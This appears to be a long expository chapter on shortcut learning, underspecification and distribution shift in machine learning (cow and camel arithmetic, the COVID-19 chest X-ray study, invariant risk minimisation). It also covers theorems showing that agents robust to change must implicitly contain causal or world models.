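Goodhart's law is a looser version of a similar idea. Landgrebe and Smith recount that the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Landgrebe and Smith apply it to AI benchmarks, where a score reflects ability only until developers start training for the score.

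Lucas's argument requires people who anticipate a policy, whereas Goodhart's law also covers cases where nobody anticipates anything. If a town pushes its barometer needles up to prevent storms, a causal model with the right arrows is enough to predict the failure. In other cases people do respond. A hospital with a four-hour limit on waiting may leave patients in ambulances outside until it is ready to start the clock, so a model of that hospital has to include what its managers stand to gain. Strathern's wording is too strong as a universal rule. A stopwatch still measures a runner's speed after the runner starts training for a better time, because the only way to get one is to run faster.

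## How an accurate model comes to rely on the wrong relationship

A change in the world harms a model only if the model was relying on what changed. Cows have the same shape on a beach as in a meadow, so a vision system that identified them by shape would do equally well in both places. Nearly every training photograph shows the cow's shape, yet vision systems often rely on the meadow. One reason is that relying on the meadow can be the best strategy by the measure used in training.

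### The arithmetic of a shortcut

Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels, and half the photographs show cows and half show camels. The animal's shape agrees with the label on 90% of photographs, both in training and in use. On the rest, blur or an odd angle makes one animal look like the other. The background agrees with the label on 95% of the training photographs, where cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand. People then use the model in a region where most farmers keep cows on sand and camels on grass, so the background agrees with the label on only 10% of photographs. The two cues are independent given the label, so a misleading background is equally common whether or not the shape misleads.

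| Per 1,000 photographs | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 855 | 90 |
| Only the shape right | 45 | 810 |
| Only the background right | 95 | 10 |
| Both cues wrong | 5 | 90 |

Suppose the shape suggests a cow but the ground is sand. The shape favours a cow by 9 to 1 and the sand favours a camel by 19 to 1, so together they favour a camel by 19 to 9. A model that makes the best use of both cues therefore follows the background whenever they disagree, which gives the same answers as ignoring the shape. It is right on 95% of photographs in training and 10% in use. A model that used only shape would be right on 90% in both, but it would make 50 more mistakes per 1,000 training photographs.

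A million more photographs from the same farms would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Whether the shortcut is worth using depends on how often conditions change. If a share $q$ of the photographs in use come from the new region, the background rule has an average accuracy of $0.95 - 0.85q$. Accuracy falls below 90% once $q$ exceeds 5.9%, or about one photograph in 17.

Neither an animal's shape nor the background causes its species. Species produces shape by the same mechanism everywhere, but the link between species and background depends on how people farm.

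In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the training distribution but fail on data from a different distribution. As a toy example, they trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have told them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. It learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Unlike in the cow example, the shortcut had no advantage in training accuracy over the intended rule. The network's design determined which rule it learned. A convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every position in the image, could not have made this mistake.

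Animals can also learn to rely on the wrong relationship. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had appeared to be using subtle differences in wall colour, which was surprising because they have poor colour vision.

### Models that tie on the test

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, separate these two kinds of failure. In a structural failure, as with the cows, the training data favour the wrong rule, so every well-trained model should have much the same defect. The other kind can occur when a training procedure is underspecified, meaning that it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. The model the engineer gets depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which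 is the number that fixes a network's starting values and the order of its training examples.

Underspecification can affect a causal model too. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everybody is still susceptible, so infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$ and the data can be used to estimate only that difference. Setting $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ gives growth of 0.2 a day, as does setting $\beta = 1.2$ and $D = 1$, so both fit the early records equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5% in the second. The equations are correct in both cases, and more precise counts from the same early weeks would barely help to distinguish them.

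D'Amour and colleagues trained the same neural network repeatedly with small changes and checked that the resulting models scored about the same on an ordinary test. They then gave the models stress tests, each of which probes one particular kind of behaviour.

| Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 photograph classifiers (ResNet-50) | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
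| 30 larger classifiers (BiT) | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photographs with altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| 100 language models that rate how similar two sentences are | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of the model's gender associations with the real share of women in each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100 language models that work out whom a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | The same correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |
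| 1,000 genetic scores for eye pressure | Similar errors on British participants | Much more varied errors on "non-British" participants |

Performance on the ordinary test also did not predict performance on the stress test well. Among the genetic scores, the rank correlation between performance on British participants and performance on the others was only 0.135, so a developer who chose the best score for British participants would have known little about how well it worked for the others.

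In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the words are the same but the first sentence does not imply the second. In the training data, sentences that share most of their words usually do follow from each other, and some copies relied on this far more than others.

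Some variation between training runs is only noise from testing on a limited number of examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained a smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on one task. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21. For a larger version the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of that variation was real. Noise of this size cannot account for a range from 0% to 66.2%. D'Amour's team also checked for noise in a test of skin-condition classifiers. Only one of the four skin types they examined showed variation that looked systematic, and they call that result exploratory.

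The two failures differ in whether fixing them reduces accuracy. In the cow example, a model that ignores the background loses five points of training accuracy, so a developer competing on a benchmark has a reason not to make the change. When models tie, a developer can get a better one without losing accuracy. For example, D'Amour's team found that a system for predicting kidney injury from hospital records relied partly on the time of day at which staff ordered blood tests. A version trained without the timestamps did just as well on the ordinary test.

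### The chest X-ray study

In 2020 many researchers published models that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports that the training data often combined two collections, one containing only infected patients and the other only uninfected ones. Any consistent difference between the collections, medical or not, separated the two groups perfectly.

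They rebuilt a data set of this type. The negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital. The positive ones came from a collection of 408 X-rays compiled from figures in scientific papers and other web sources. For comparison, they made a second data set from one region of Spain, with 96,270 negative X-rays from a single hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several. They expected the second set to contain fewer shortcuts.

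DeGrave and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On new X-rays from the data set they had trained on, their models scored 0.992 for one data set and 0.995 for the other. On the data set they had not trained on, the same models scored 0.76 and 0.70, so the Spanish data had not prevented the problem. The models' advantage over guessing fell by about half in one case and by 60% in the other.

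The team then tested other explanations for the drop. The gap was no smaller for two simpler models, so the network's complexity did not seem to explain it. The gap also remained when the team counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This second test checked whether the task had changed, since X-rays in scientific papers are likely to show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests.

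To find out what the models relied on, the researchers first made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letter marking the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges. The researchers then trained a separate pair of networks to make negative X-rays look convincingly positive and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also changed the letters and edges, and the original models usually assigned the altered images to the other class.

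Both methods only suggest what a model uses, so the team also edited X-rays directly, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense on the model's input. They swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The model's probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half. For the positive image it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the marker mattered but was not the model's only evidence. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they appeared more often in the positive collection, also raised the probability. These edits show that the model used the markers and the position of the shoulders, but testing a few images can't show how much of its overall accuracy came from them.

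Even the external scores may overstate how well the models detect disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, about as well in new hospitals as in the original ones. If such a feature is associated with COVID-19 in both data sets, a model can use it and still pass the external test. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease, though they inferred this from several pieces of evidence and did not measure the share directly.

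The study probably describes a near miss more than a cause of harm. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reports evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent" because doctors had laboratory tests.

### Large pretrained models

Those classifiers learned one task from a narrow set of images. Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn from far more varied data, and no single label dominates their training. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they still rely on misleading associations. The team began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that seemed to come from a misleading association, such as calling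 the weather rainy because somebody is holding an umbrella in the sunshine. The team then generated pictures with and without the misleading feature, and kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three leading models by 30 percentage points or more.

On the 124 original pictures, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. These scores exaggerate the problem, because the team selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong. The generated pictures with the misleading feature are a fairer test, though they were also selected. OpenAI's o3 scored 50% on them and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

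During the selection process, human reviewers attributed 194 of GPT-4o's errors to a misleading association, which is under 2% of its errors and about one question in 290. The true number could be higher, since GPT-4o did the first round of screening and may have missed cases. Still, shortcuts explain only a small part of these models' errors on ordinary questions.

Yang and colleagues also tried to stop models from relying on shortcuts. Telling GPT-4o to look out for misleading features raised its score on the original pictures from 16% to 42%. Further training of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated pictures of many different shortcuts raised its score from 35% to 78% on shortcuts it had not trained on, but its overall performance fell by 14%. This drop is consistent with the cow example, because a model that stops using a cue that is usually right will do worse on the usual cases.

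Newer models still have some of this problem. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) gave 14 models only the text of questions about audio and video recordings. They scored 9 to 23 points above the 25% expected from guessing, with an average of 16 points above. With the recordings, they averaged about 73%, or 48 points above guessing. So the wording of the questions could account for at most about a third of their advantage over guessing, unless it helps more when the recordings are present. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that vision-language models often still rely on backgrounds, and proposes a way to remove particular associations after training.

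### Training for relationships that stay the same

Some associations change from place to place, so an obvious remedy is to collect data from several places and keep only the associations that don't change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this idea into a statistical method, invariant causal prediction, in 2016. Suppose a researcher has records from several districts and wants to predict a harvest from the rainfall and the number of lorries that farmers hire to carry the crop. For every subset of these variables, the method tests whether the distribution of the harvest given that subset is the same in all districts. Rainfall alone passes because rain affects crops in the same way everywhere, but any subset that includes lorries fails because the number hired per tonne depends on local prices. The method returns only the variables that appear in every subset that passed.

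If the districts differ in ways that don't alter the mechanism that produces the harvest, and the researcher has measured all the relevant causes, the method guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that every variable it returns is a direct cause. But the method is cautious and can return nothing. It does so for the cows and camels, because half the animals are cows everywhere and so the empty set of variables passes the test. That result is correct, since neither cue causes the species, but it doesn't help anybody label photographs.

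The method also needs a list of meaningful variables, and a photograph is only a grid of pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation in 2019 for such cases. It learns a representation $\phi$, which turns the input into a set of features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The objective that Fokoué gives amounts to

$$\min_{\phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w, \phi), \quad \text{where } R^e(w, \phi) \le R^e(v, \phi) \text{ for every classifier } v \text{ and every training environment } e.$$

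Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Minimizing the sum alone would be ordinary training on the pooled data. The condition also requires the same classifier to be the best one for those features in each environment separately. Suppose the background agrees with the label on 95% of photographs in one country and 80% in another. After seeing grass, the right odds on a cow are 19 to 1 in the first country and 4 to 1 in the second. No single classifier is best in both, so the condition rules out the background. It allows the shape, which gives odds of 9 to 1 in both countries.

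Nobody can solve this problem directly for a large network, so in practice engineers minimise

$$\sum_{e} \left( R^e(h) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0} R^e(w \cdot h) \right\|^2 \right).$$

The second term multiplies the output of the model $h$ by a number $w$ and measures how quickly the loss would change if $w$ moved away from 1. It is large if the model is too confident in one country and not confident enough in another. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

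The original demonstration closely resembled the cow example. Arjovsky's team coloured handwritten digits so that the colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in another and 10% in the test. The digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time in all three. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 17% on the test, and one trained with invariant risk minimisation scored 67%.

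Fokoué presents the method as the remedy for failures under distribution shift, provided the training environments are diverse enough. That condition is very hard to meet. In the simplest failure, the background agrees with the label 95% of the time in every training country, so the background passes the test and the method keeps it.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) that the method can fail even when every misleading feature varies. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and suppose the model can measure how green and how bright the background is. In the first country greenness averages $3y$ and brightness $y$, and in the second country greenness averages $y$ and brightness $3y$. Each measurement has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Both averages change between the countries, but the sum of the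 two measurements averages $4y$ in both, with the same noise. A classifier that uses only the sum passes the invariance test and is right 99.8% of the time, so the method selects it over one that uses shape. In a third country where the averages are $-y$ and $-3y$, the same classifier is right 0.2% of the time.

A third training country would usually have exposed this. Rosenfeld and his colleagues show that, in such linear models, there must be more training environments than misleading features. Two environments were enough for the coloured digits because colour was the only misleading feature, but photographs may have hundreds. For non-linear models, they construct a predictor that almost satisfies the penalised objective but behaves like an ordinary model on test data that differ enough from the training data. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) adds that several different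 predictors can all be invariant, particularly when environments are few, so invariance training can itself be underspecified, meaning that the objective may not determine which predictor the engineer gets.

These results refute a general guarantee, but a method may still work well in practice without one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, tested this with DomainBed, a set of seven image data sets that each contain several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. Each method was trained on all environments but one and tested on the one left out, with the same network and the same effort in choosing settings. Average accuracy was 66.6% for ordinary training on the pooled data, 65.4% for invariant risk minimisation, and 67.5% for the best of the 14 methods.

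On the coloured digits, one of the seven data sets, the result depended on how the researchers chose settings such as $\lambda$. When they used only data from the training environments, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation both scored about 52%. When they used data from the test environment, ordinary training scored 58% and invariant risk minimisation scored 68%. So the method did better on the problem used to showcase it only when its settings were chosen with test data, which an engineer preparing for an unknown change would not have.

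Later work makes the case for dropping unstable variables look even weaker, at least for everyday changes. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) identified the variables that plausibly cause the outcome in 16 prediction tasks, in areas such as health, employment and education. On every task, models that used all the variables were more accurate than models that used only the plausible causes, both where they had trained and in new places. The cow example shows how this can happen. If the background's agreement with the label had dropped from 95% to 92%, instead of to 10%, the background would still have predicted the label better than the shape did.

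Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks are of this mild kind, and so cannot show whether a method protects against an association that reverses. If they are right, DomainBed's tie is weaker evidence against invariance training than it seems. Even so, nobody has shown the method to be reliably better on realistic data.

### Recovering the variables themselves

Causal representation learning is more ambitious. It tries to recover the variables that a causal model would describe (such as the animal, the ground and the light), and how they affect one another, from raw data such as pixels. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen particularly emphasize it in their list of open problems. A system with these variables could apply causal inference methods to photographs and replace the link between animal and ground without relearning what a cow looks like.

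The main obstacle is identifiability. Suppose an object's size and brightness determine every picture and, on suitable scales, are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Their sum and difference, suitably rescaled, would describe the same pictures and also be independent and normally distributed, so the pictures alone don't show which pair is the real one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved more generally that no method can use unlabelled examples to separate the underlying factors without assumptions about the model and the data.

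In some cases, interventions can show which causal model is correct. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2023) proved that, when all the relationships in a system are linear, data from one intervention on each hidden variable are enough to identify the model, but leaving out even one can make that impossible. A biology laboratory that can switch off genes one at a time can collect such data. Collections of photographs from the web rarely record what anybody changed, so engineers lack the data they would need for most current models.

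### Broader data

The simpler remedy is to train on data in which the misleading association is weaker. Suppose an engineer adds photographs from the region where camels stand on grass. Once they make up more than 5.9% of the training set, the background agrees with the label less than 90% of the time overall. The best rule is then to follow the shape whenever the cues disagree, and ordinary training finds a model that is right 90% of the time in both regions. Adding a million more photographs from the original farms would not have this effect.

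Experiments on photographs broadly support this. The larger classifiers in D'Amour's study had first trained on 300 million images. They scored 55.5% on the same heavily pixelated photographs, against 19.7% for the smaller ones, and 52% against 26% on photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. Because the classifiers differed in size as well as training data, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) studied CLIP, an unusually robust model that learned from captioned images on the web. They found that its robustness came mainly from the variety of its training data, and that the captions and the training method contributed little. However, the larger classifiers in D'Amour's study still differed from one another on the stress tests, so variety did not remove underspecification.

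The cow calculation assumes that the photographs don't reveal which region they come from. If they do, a model can learn a separate rule for each region, and it may then fail in a third. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* found signs of this in X-rays. Pneumonia was much more common at one of two hospital systems, so ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when tested on each system separately, which suggests that part of its combined score came from telling the systems apart. At a third hospital it scored 0.815, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for networks trained on a single system. Training on both systems therefore seems to have helped, although the margins of error overlap. The combined test greatly overstated the benefit.

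Neither pooling nor invariance training can help with some data sets, such as the COVID-19 collections in which every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. No source contained both kinds of patient, so within each source a model predicts best by always giving the same answer. The remedy is to collect the images differently. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for two shortcuts, differences in sharpness and in contrast, in four COVID-19 data sets. It found both in the one that computer scientists had assembled from public sources, and neither in the three that medical professionals had curated.

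Careful collection still depends on knowing which differences to look for. DeGrave and colleagues had chosen their Spanish X-rays to avoid the obvious differences, and only the test on other hospitals' images showed that the models had learned others.

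## Whether coping with change requires a causal model

More varied data protects a system only against changes that the data covers. In 2018, Pearl made the broader claim that no system can be robust to a changed environment without a causal model of it. Researchers have since proved a version of that claim under demanding conditions, but the result supports the case against AI less than its wording suggests.

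### What observation leaves open

The starting point is the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved about Pearl's three levels. Write $L_1(M)$ for all the probabilities that a causal model $M$ implies for passive observation, and $L_2(M)$ for all those it implies under interventions. For almost every causal model $M$ there is another model $M'$ such that

$$L_1(M') = L_1(M) \quad \text{but} \quad L_2(M') \neq L_2(M).$$

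So even unlimited records don't determine the effects of all interventions without further assumptions. "Almost every" here means that if someone drew a model's probabilities at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero.

In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), Ibeling and Icard proved that observational probabilities never determine all the interventional ones without assumptions. The barometer's records, for example, fit both $X \to Y$ and $Y \to X$. Even if the records showed no association, $X$ might still affect $Y$ while some unrecorded factor exactly cancelled the effect. Experimental results can sometimes determine the counterfactuals, however, as they do in a fully deterministic system.

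The missing information can be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems of $n$ variables in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about observations, but answering every question about interventions requires a number of bits that grows with $n^2$. Multiplying the number of variables by ten therefore multiplies the missing information by about a hundred. These are worst cases, and the paper gives them as one reason why training on prediction alone need not produce competence with interventions.

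The hierarchy theorem does not show that good decisions require causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem concerns the complete list of causal effects, and a decision usually depends on much less. A doctor choosing between two drugs needs to know which works better, not by how much. Some systems can also learn from the results of their own actions, as well as from observational data.

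Transportability theory comes closer to the problem of change. Pearl and Bareinboim developed it to determine when a result from one setting carries over to another. Suppose a trial in a city finds that a drug cures 80% of patients under 65 and 50% of older ones. A fifth of the city's patients are older, so the overall cure rate is 74%. In a seaside town, three-fifths of patients are older. If $z$ is the age group and a star marks the town, the predicted cure rate is

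$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z) \, P^*(z) = 0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.62.$$

This is right only if age is the one relevant difference between the two places. The user states that assumption by marking on a causal diagram which mechanisms may differ, and the theory then shows whether the available data are enough for an answer.

But neural networks also rely on other kinds of assumptions, such as that an object stays the same object when it moves across a picture. These assumptions might let a network cope with many changes without any causal knowledge. Transportability theory can't rule this out, because it covers only assumptions about causes.

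### Three theorems about decisions

Richens and Everitt, who work at Google DeepMind, therefore assumed only that a system copes with change, and asked what could be inferred from its decisions. They assumed nothing about how it had learned or what was inside it.

In their set-up, an agent sees some features of its environment and makes one decision, $D$. The result has a utility, $U$, which depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. An image classifier fits this description, with the label as the decision and the negative of the loss as the utility. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, $\pi$. Its regret is the expected utility it gives up compared with the best policy, $\pi^*$:

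$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

The environment changes through local interventions. A local intervention replaces a variable's value $v$ with $f(v)$, where $f$ doesn't depend on any other variable. It can fix the value, add a constant to it, or swap yes and no. Richens and Everitt chose this kind of change because it makes sense whichever way the causal arrows point, whereas making $Y$ depend on $X$ would create a loop if $X$ already depended on $Y$. They also allow mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability $q$ and another with probability $1 - q$.

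Theorem 1 covers agents that make the best decision after every mixture of local interventions. In almost all environments, one can work out from their decisions alone the causal diagram of all the variables that influence the utility, and all its probabilities.

Theorem 2 allows regret of up to $\delta$ after each change. The decisions then determine an approximate causal model. Its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and it may lack some weak causal links.

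Theorem 3 is the converse. An accurate causal model is enough to find the best decision after any known change in the mechanisms, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

### Reading the model off the decisions

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't make random decisions to see what happens. To decide well there and after every other such change, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases affect each other and the symptoms. A medical AI that could decide well after all these changes would need the same knowledge.

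A smaller case shows how an observer could extract this knowledge. Suppose a patient may have two hidden diseases, $X$ and $Y$, and a doctor decides whether to give a painkiller. Giving it is worth $+1$ if the patient has $Y$ and $-1$ otherwise, and withholding it is worth 0. The observer wants to know $p$, the probability that a patient has $Y$ after somebody has cured $X$.

Say that $p$ is really 0.2. If somebody cures $X$ in every patient, giving the painkiller is worth $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, so the doctor withholds it. If somebody cures $X$ and also infects every patient with $Y$, which is possible at least in a thought experiment, the doctor gives it. Now mix the two, with a share $q$ of patients only cured of $X$ and the rest also infected with $Y$. The painkiller is worth

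$$q(2p - 1) + (1 - q) = 1 - 1.6q,$$

which is zero at $q = 0.625$. The observer sees the doctor's decision switch at that point, sets the left-hand side to zero, and gets $p = 1 - 1/(2q) = 0.2$.

The observer can then repeat the procedure with patients who have all been given $X$. If the doctor now switches at $q = 0.833$, the probability of $Y$ is 0.4, so the observer has learned, without examining any patients, that $X$ makes $Y$ more likely. The full proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the utility to the variables that affect those.

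Regret makes the switching point less precise. A doctor with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch anywhere between $q = 0.56$ and $q = 0.69$, which would put the observer's estimate of $p$ between 0.11 and 0.27. If having $X$ raised the chance of $Y$ only from 0.2 to 0.25, the observer could miss the link.

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated an agent that chose at random whenever both decisions were within its regret bound. Even when the bound was 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions, the method found the right causal structure in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. They calculated the agents' decisions from the known environments instead of training networks. The simulation supports the claim that one can recover a causal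 model from competent decisions, but it gives no evidence that training produces such competence.

### What the assumptions cost

| Assumption | What it costs |
|---|---|
| The agent has low regret after every mixture of local interventions, on every variable that influences the utility, including those it can't see | Nobody could test a real system on all of these. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have only part of the causal model |
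| The agent knows which change has occurred | Nothing for Theorems 1 and 2, because coping without being told is harder. But Theorem 3 promises good decisions only if the agent knows what changed |
| The decision does not affect the environment | The theorems leave out driving, trading and most control tasks, though Richens and Everitt expect the proofs to extend to them |
| The best decision depends on the environment | The theorems leave out tasks where one decision is always best, which require no knowledge |
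| The environment is not finely tuned | The theorems leave out some special cases, such as a variable that changes only the spread of an outcome when the decision depends on its average |

When Richens and Everitt say that an agent meeting these conditions has learned a causal model, they mean that its policy contains the same information as the model. Suppose the doctor works from a printed list that gives one decision for each mixture of patients. The list doesn't mention diseases or causes, and the doctor may never think about them, but anyone with the list could work out that $p = 0.2$. The theorem doesn't show that an agent consults a causal model or could explain one.

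Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, this result limits what a training procedure can learn from observational data alone. Suppose a procedure used only such data and always produced a policy that copes with every local intervention. The policy would determine the causal model, so the data would determine it too, which the hierarchy theorem rules out. The procedure must therefore fail in at least one of the environments that fit its data. For instance, the same barometer records could fit a world where the weather moves the needle and one where the needle moves the weather. If someone reverses the dial, a forecaster should reverse the old rule in the first world and keep it in the second. Whichever response a procedure derives from the records will be right on 90% of days in one world and 10% in the other. The procedure may still choose the right response for the actual world, through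 luck or because its designers built in a correct assumption.

### Agents that pursue many goals

The idea that control requires a model is much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which shows that some best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. They counted any such fixed response as a model. If a sluice keeper does best by leaving the gate open whatever the river does, that policy counts as a model too. People often cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, which is much more than it shows.

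Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a stronger result about agents whose actions affect their environment. Here $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. The agent receives goals that consist of up to $n$ steps in order, or of a choice between several such sequences. On every goal, its chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

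$$\left| \hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a) \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2 P_{ss'}(a)(1 - P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof again uses a switching point. Suppose a robot's grip works with probability 0.7. The robot achieves its goal if it turns left and then grips successfully at most $k$ times in 100 attempts, or if it turns right and then succeeds more than $k$ times. A competent robot turns right when $k$ is well below 70 and left when $k$ is well above it. The value of $k$ at which it switches from right to left therefore reveals the probability.

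For goals of up to 101 steps and a failure rate $\delta$ of 10%, the formula guarantees that the estimate of the robot's grip is within 0.07 of the truth. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a crash, the same agent's choices are only guaranteed to reveal that chance to within 0.0047, nearly five times its actual value. Reducing the error to a tenth of the chance would require goals of more than 220,000 steps. So an agent can meet a demanding standard of competence without having learned how likely a rare accident is.

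Agents that only try to get the right result from their next action need no world model. Their choice between two actions shows which is better, but not how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that even the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no limits on the probability that any single action will work.

The 2025 theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities never change, so it covers new goals but not changed environments. Adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge. For example, suppose a boiler's temperature and pressure move together within a single time step. To plan its actions, an agent only has to predict the next pair of readings, and almost any set of predictions is compatible with either temperature driving pressure or pressure driving temperature. If an engineer then fits a valve that holds the pressure down,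 the agent needs to know which one drives the other.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that didn't meet the paper's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely on some goals. The world models recovered from the agents' choices still had a low average error, which fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

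### Realistic agents

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent is less than optimal, its failure rate will exceed any given level below 100% on some long enough goal. The proof covers agents that always choose the same action in the same state for a given goal. Failure rates could rise this way when small shortfalls multiply. An agent that does 99% as well as the best policy at each step does 37% as well over 100 steps, and less than 1% as well over 500. With these figures, the upper limit on error from the formula above falls until about 100 steps and then rises. For an event with a probability of 0.5, the limit never falls below about 0.12.

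This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which fixes a maximum length. But it means we can learn little about a realistic agent from one guarantee for its entire world model, since the agent may often succeed with a completely wrong model of things that don't matter to its goals. Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. The error for a certified transition is roughly $1/(2n)$ plus a term proportional to $\delta$. However, their algorithm requires a reference value for that transition's probability, so whoever does the certifying must already know the environment.

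Another way to relax the requirement is to limit the average regret over a set of tasks instead of the failure rate on each one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that an agent's choices still determine a world model with a small average error, even if the agent sometimes chooses at random. The model includes the effects of the agent's own actions, which are interventions, but it generally doesn't determine counterfactuals.

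What an agent must know depends on the tasks it is tested on. If the agent only bets on whether an event is more likely than not, it will bet the same way whether it puts the chance at 60% or 90%. Telling these two estimates apart requires bets at several odds. Nayebi concludes more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. A good score on familiar tasks therefore doesn't imply that an agent has the knowledge it would need for an unfamiliar one.

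*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the 2025 theorem to agents that randomise their choices, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent can reach a failure rate of one half by tossing a coin between the two branches of each goal, and its choices then reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that if the agent does not randomise, much simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between $r$ successes in a row and $s$ failures in a row.

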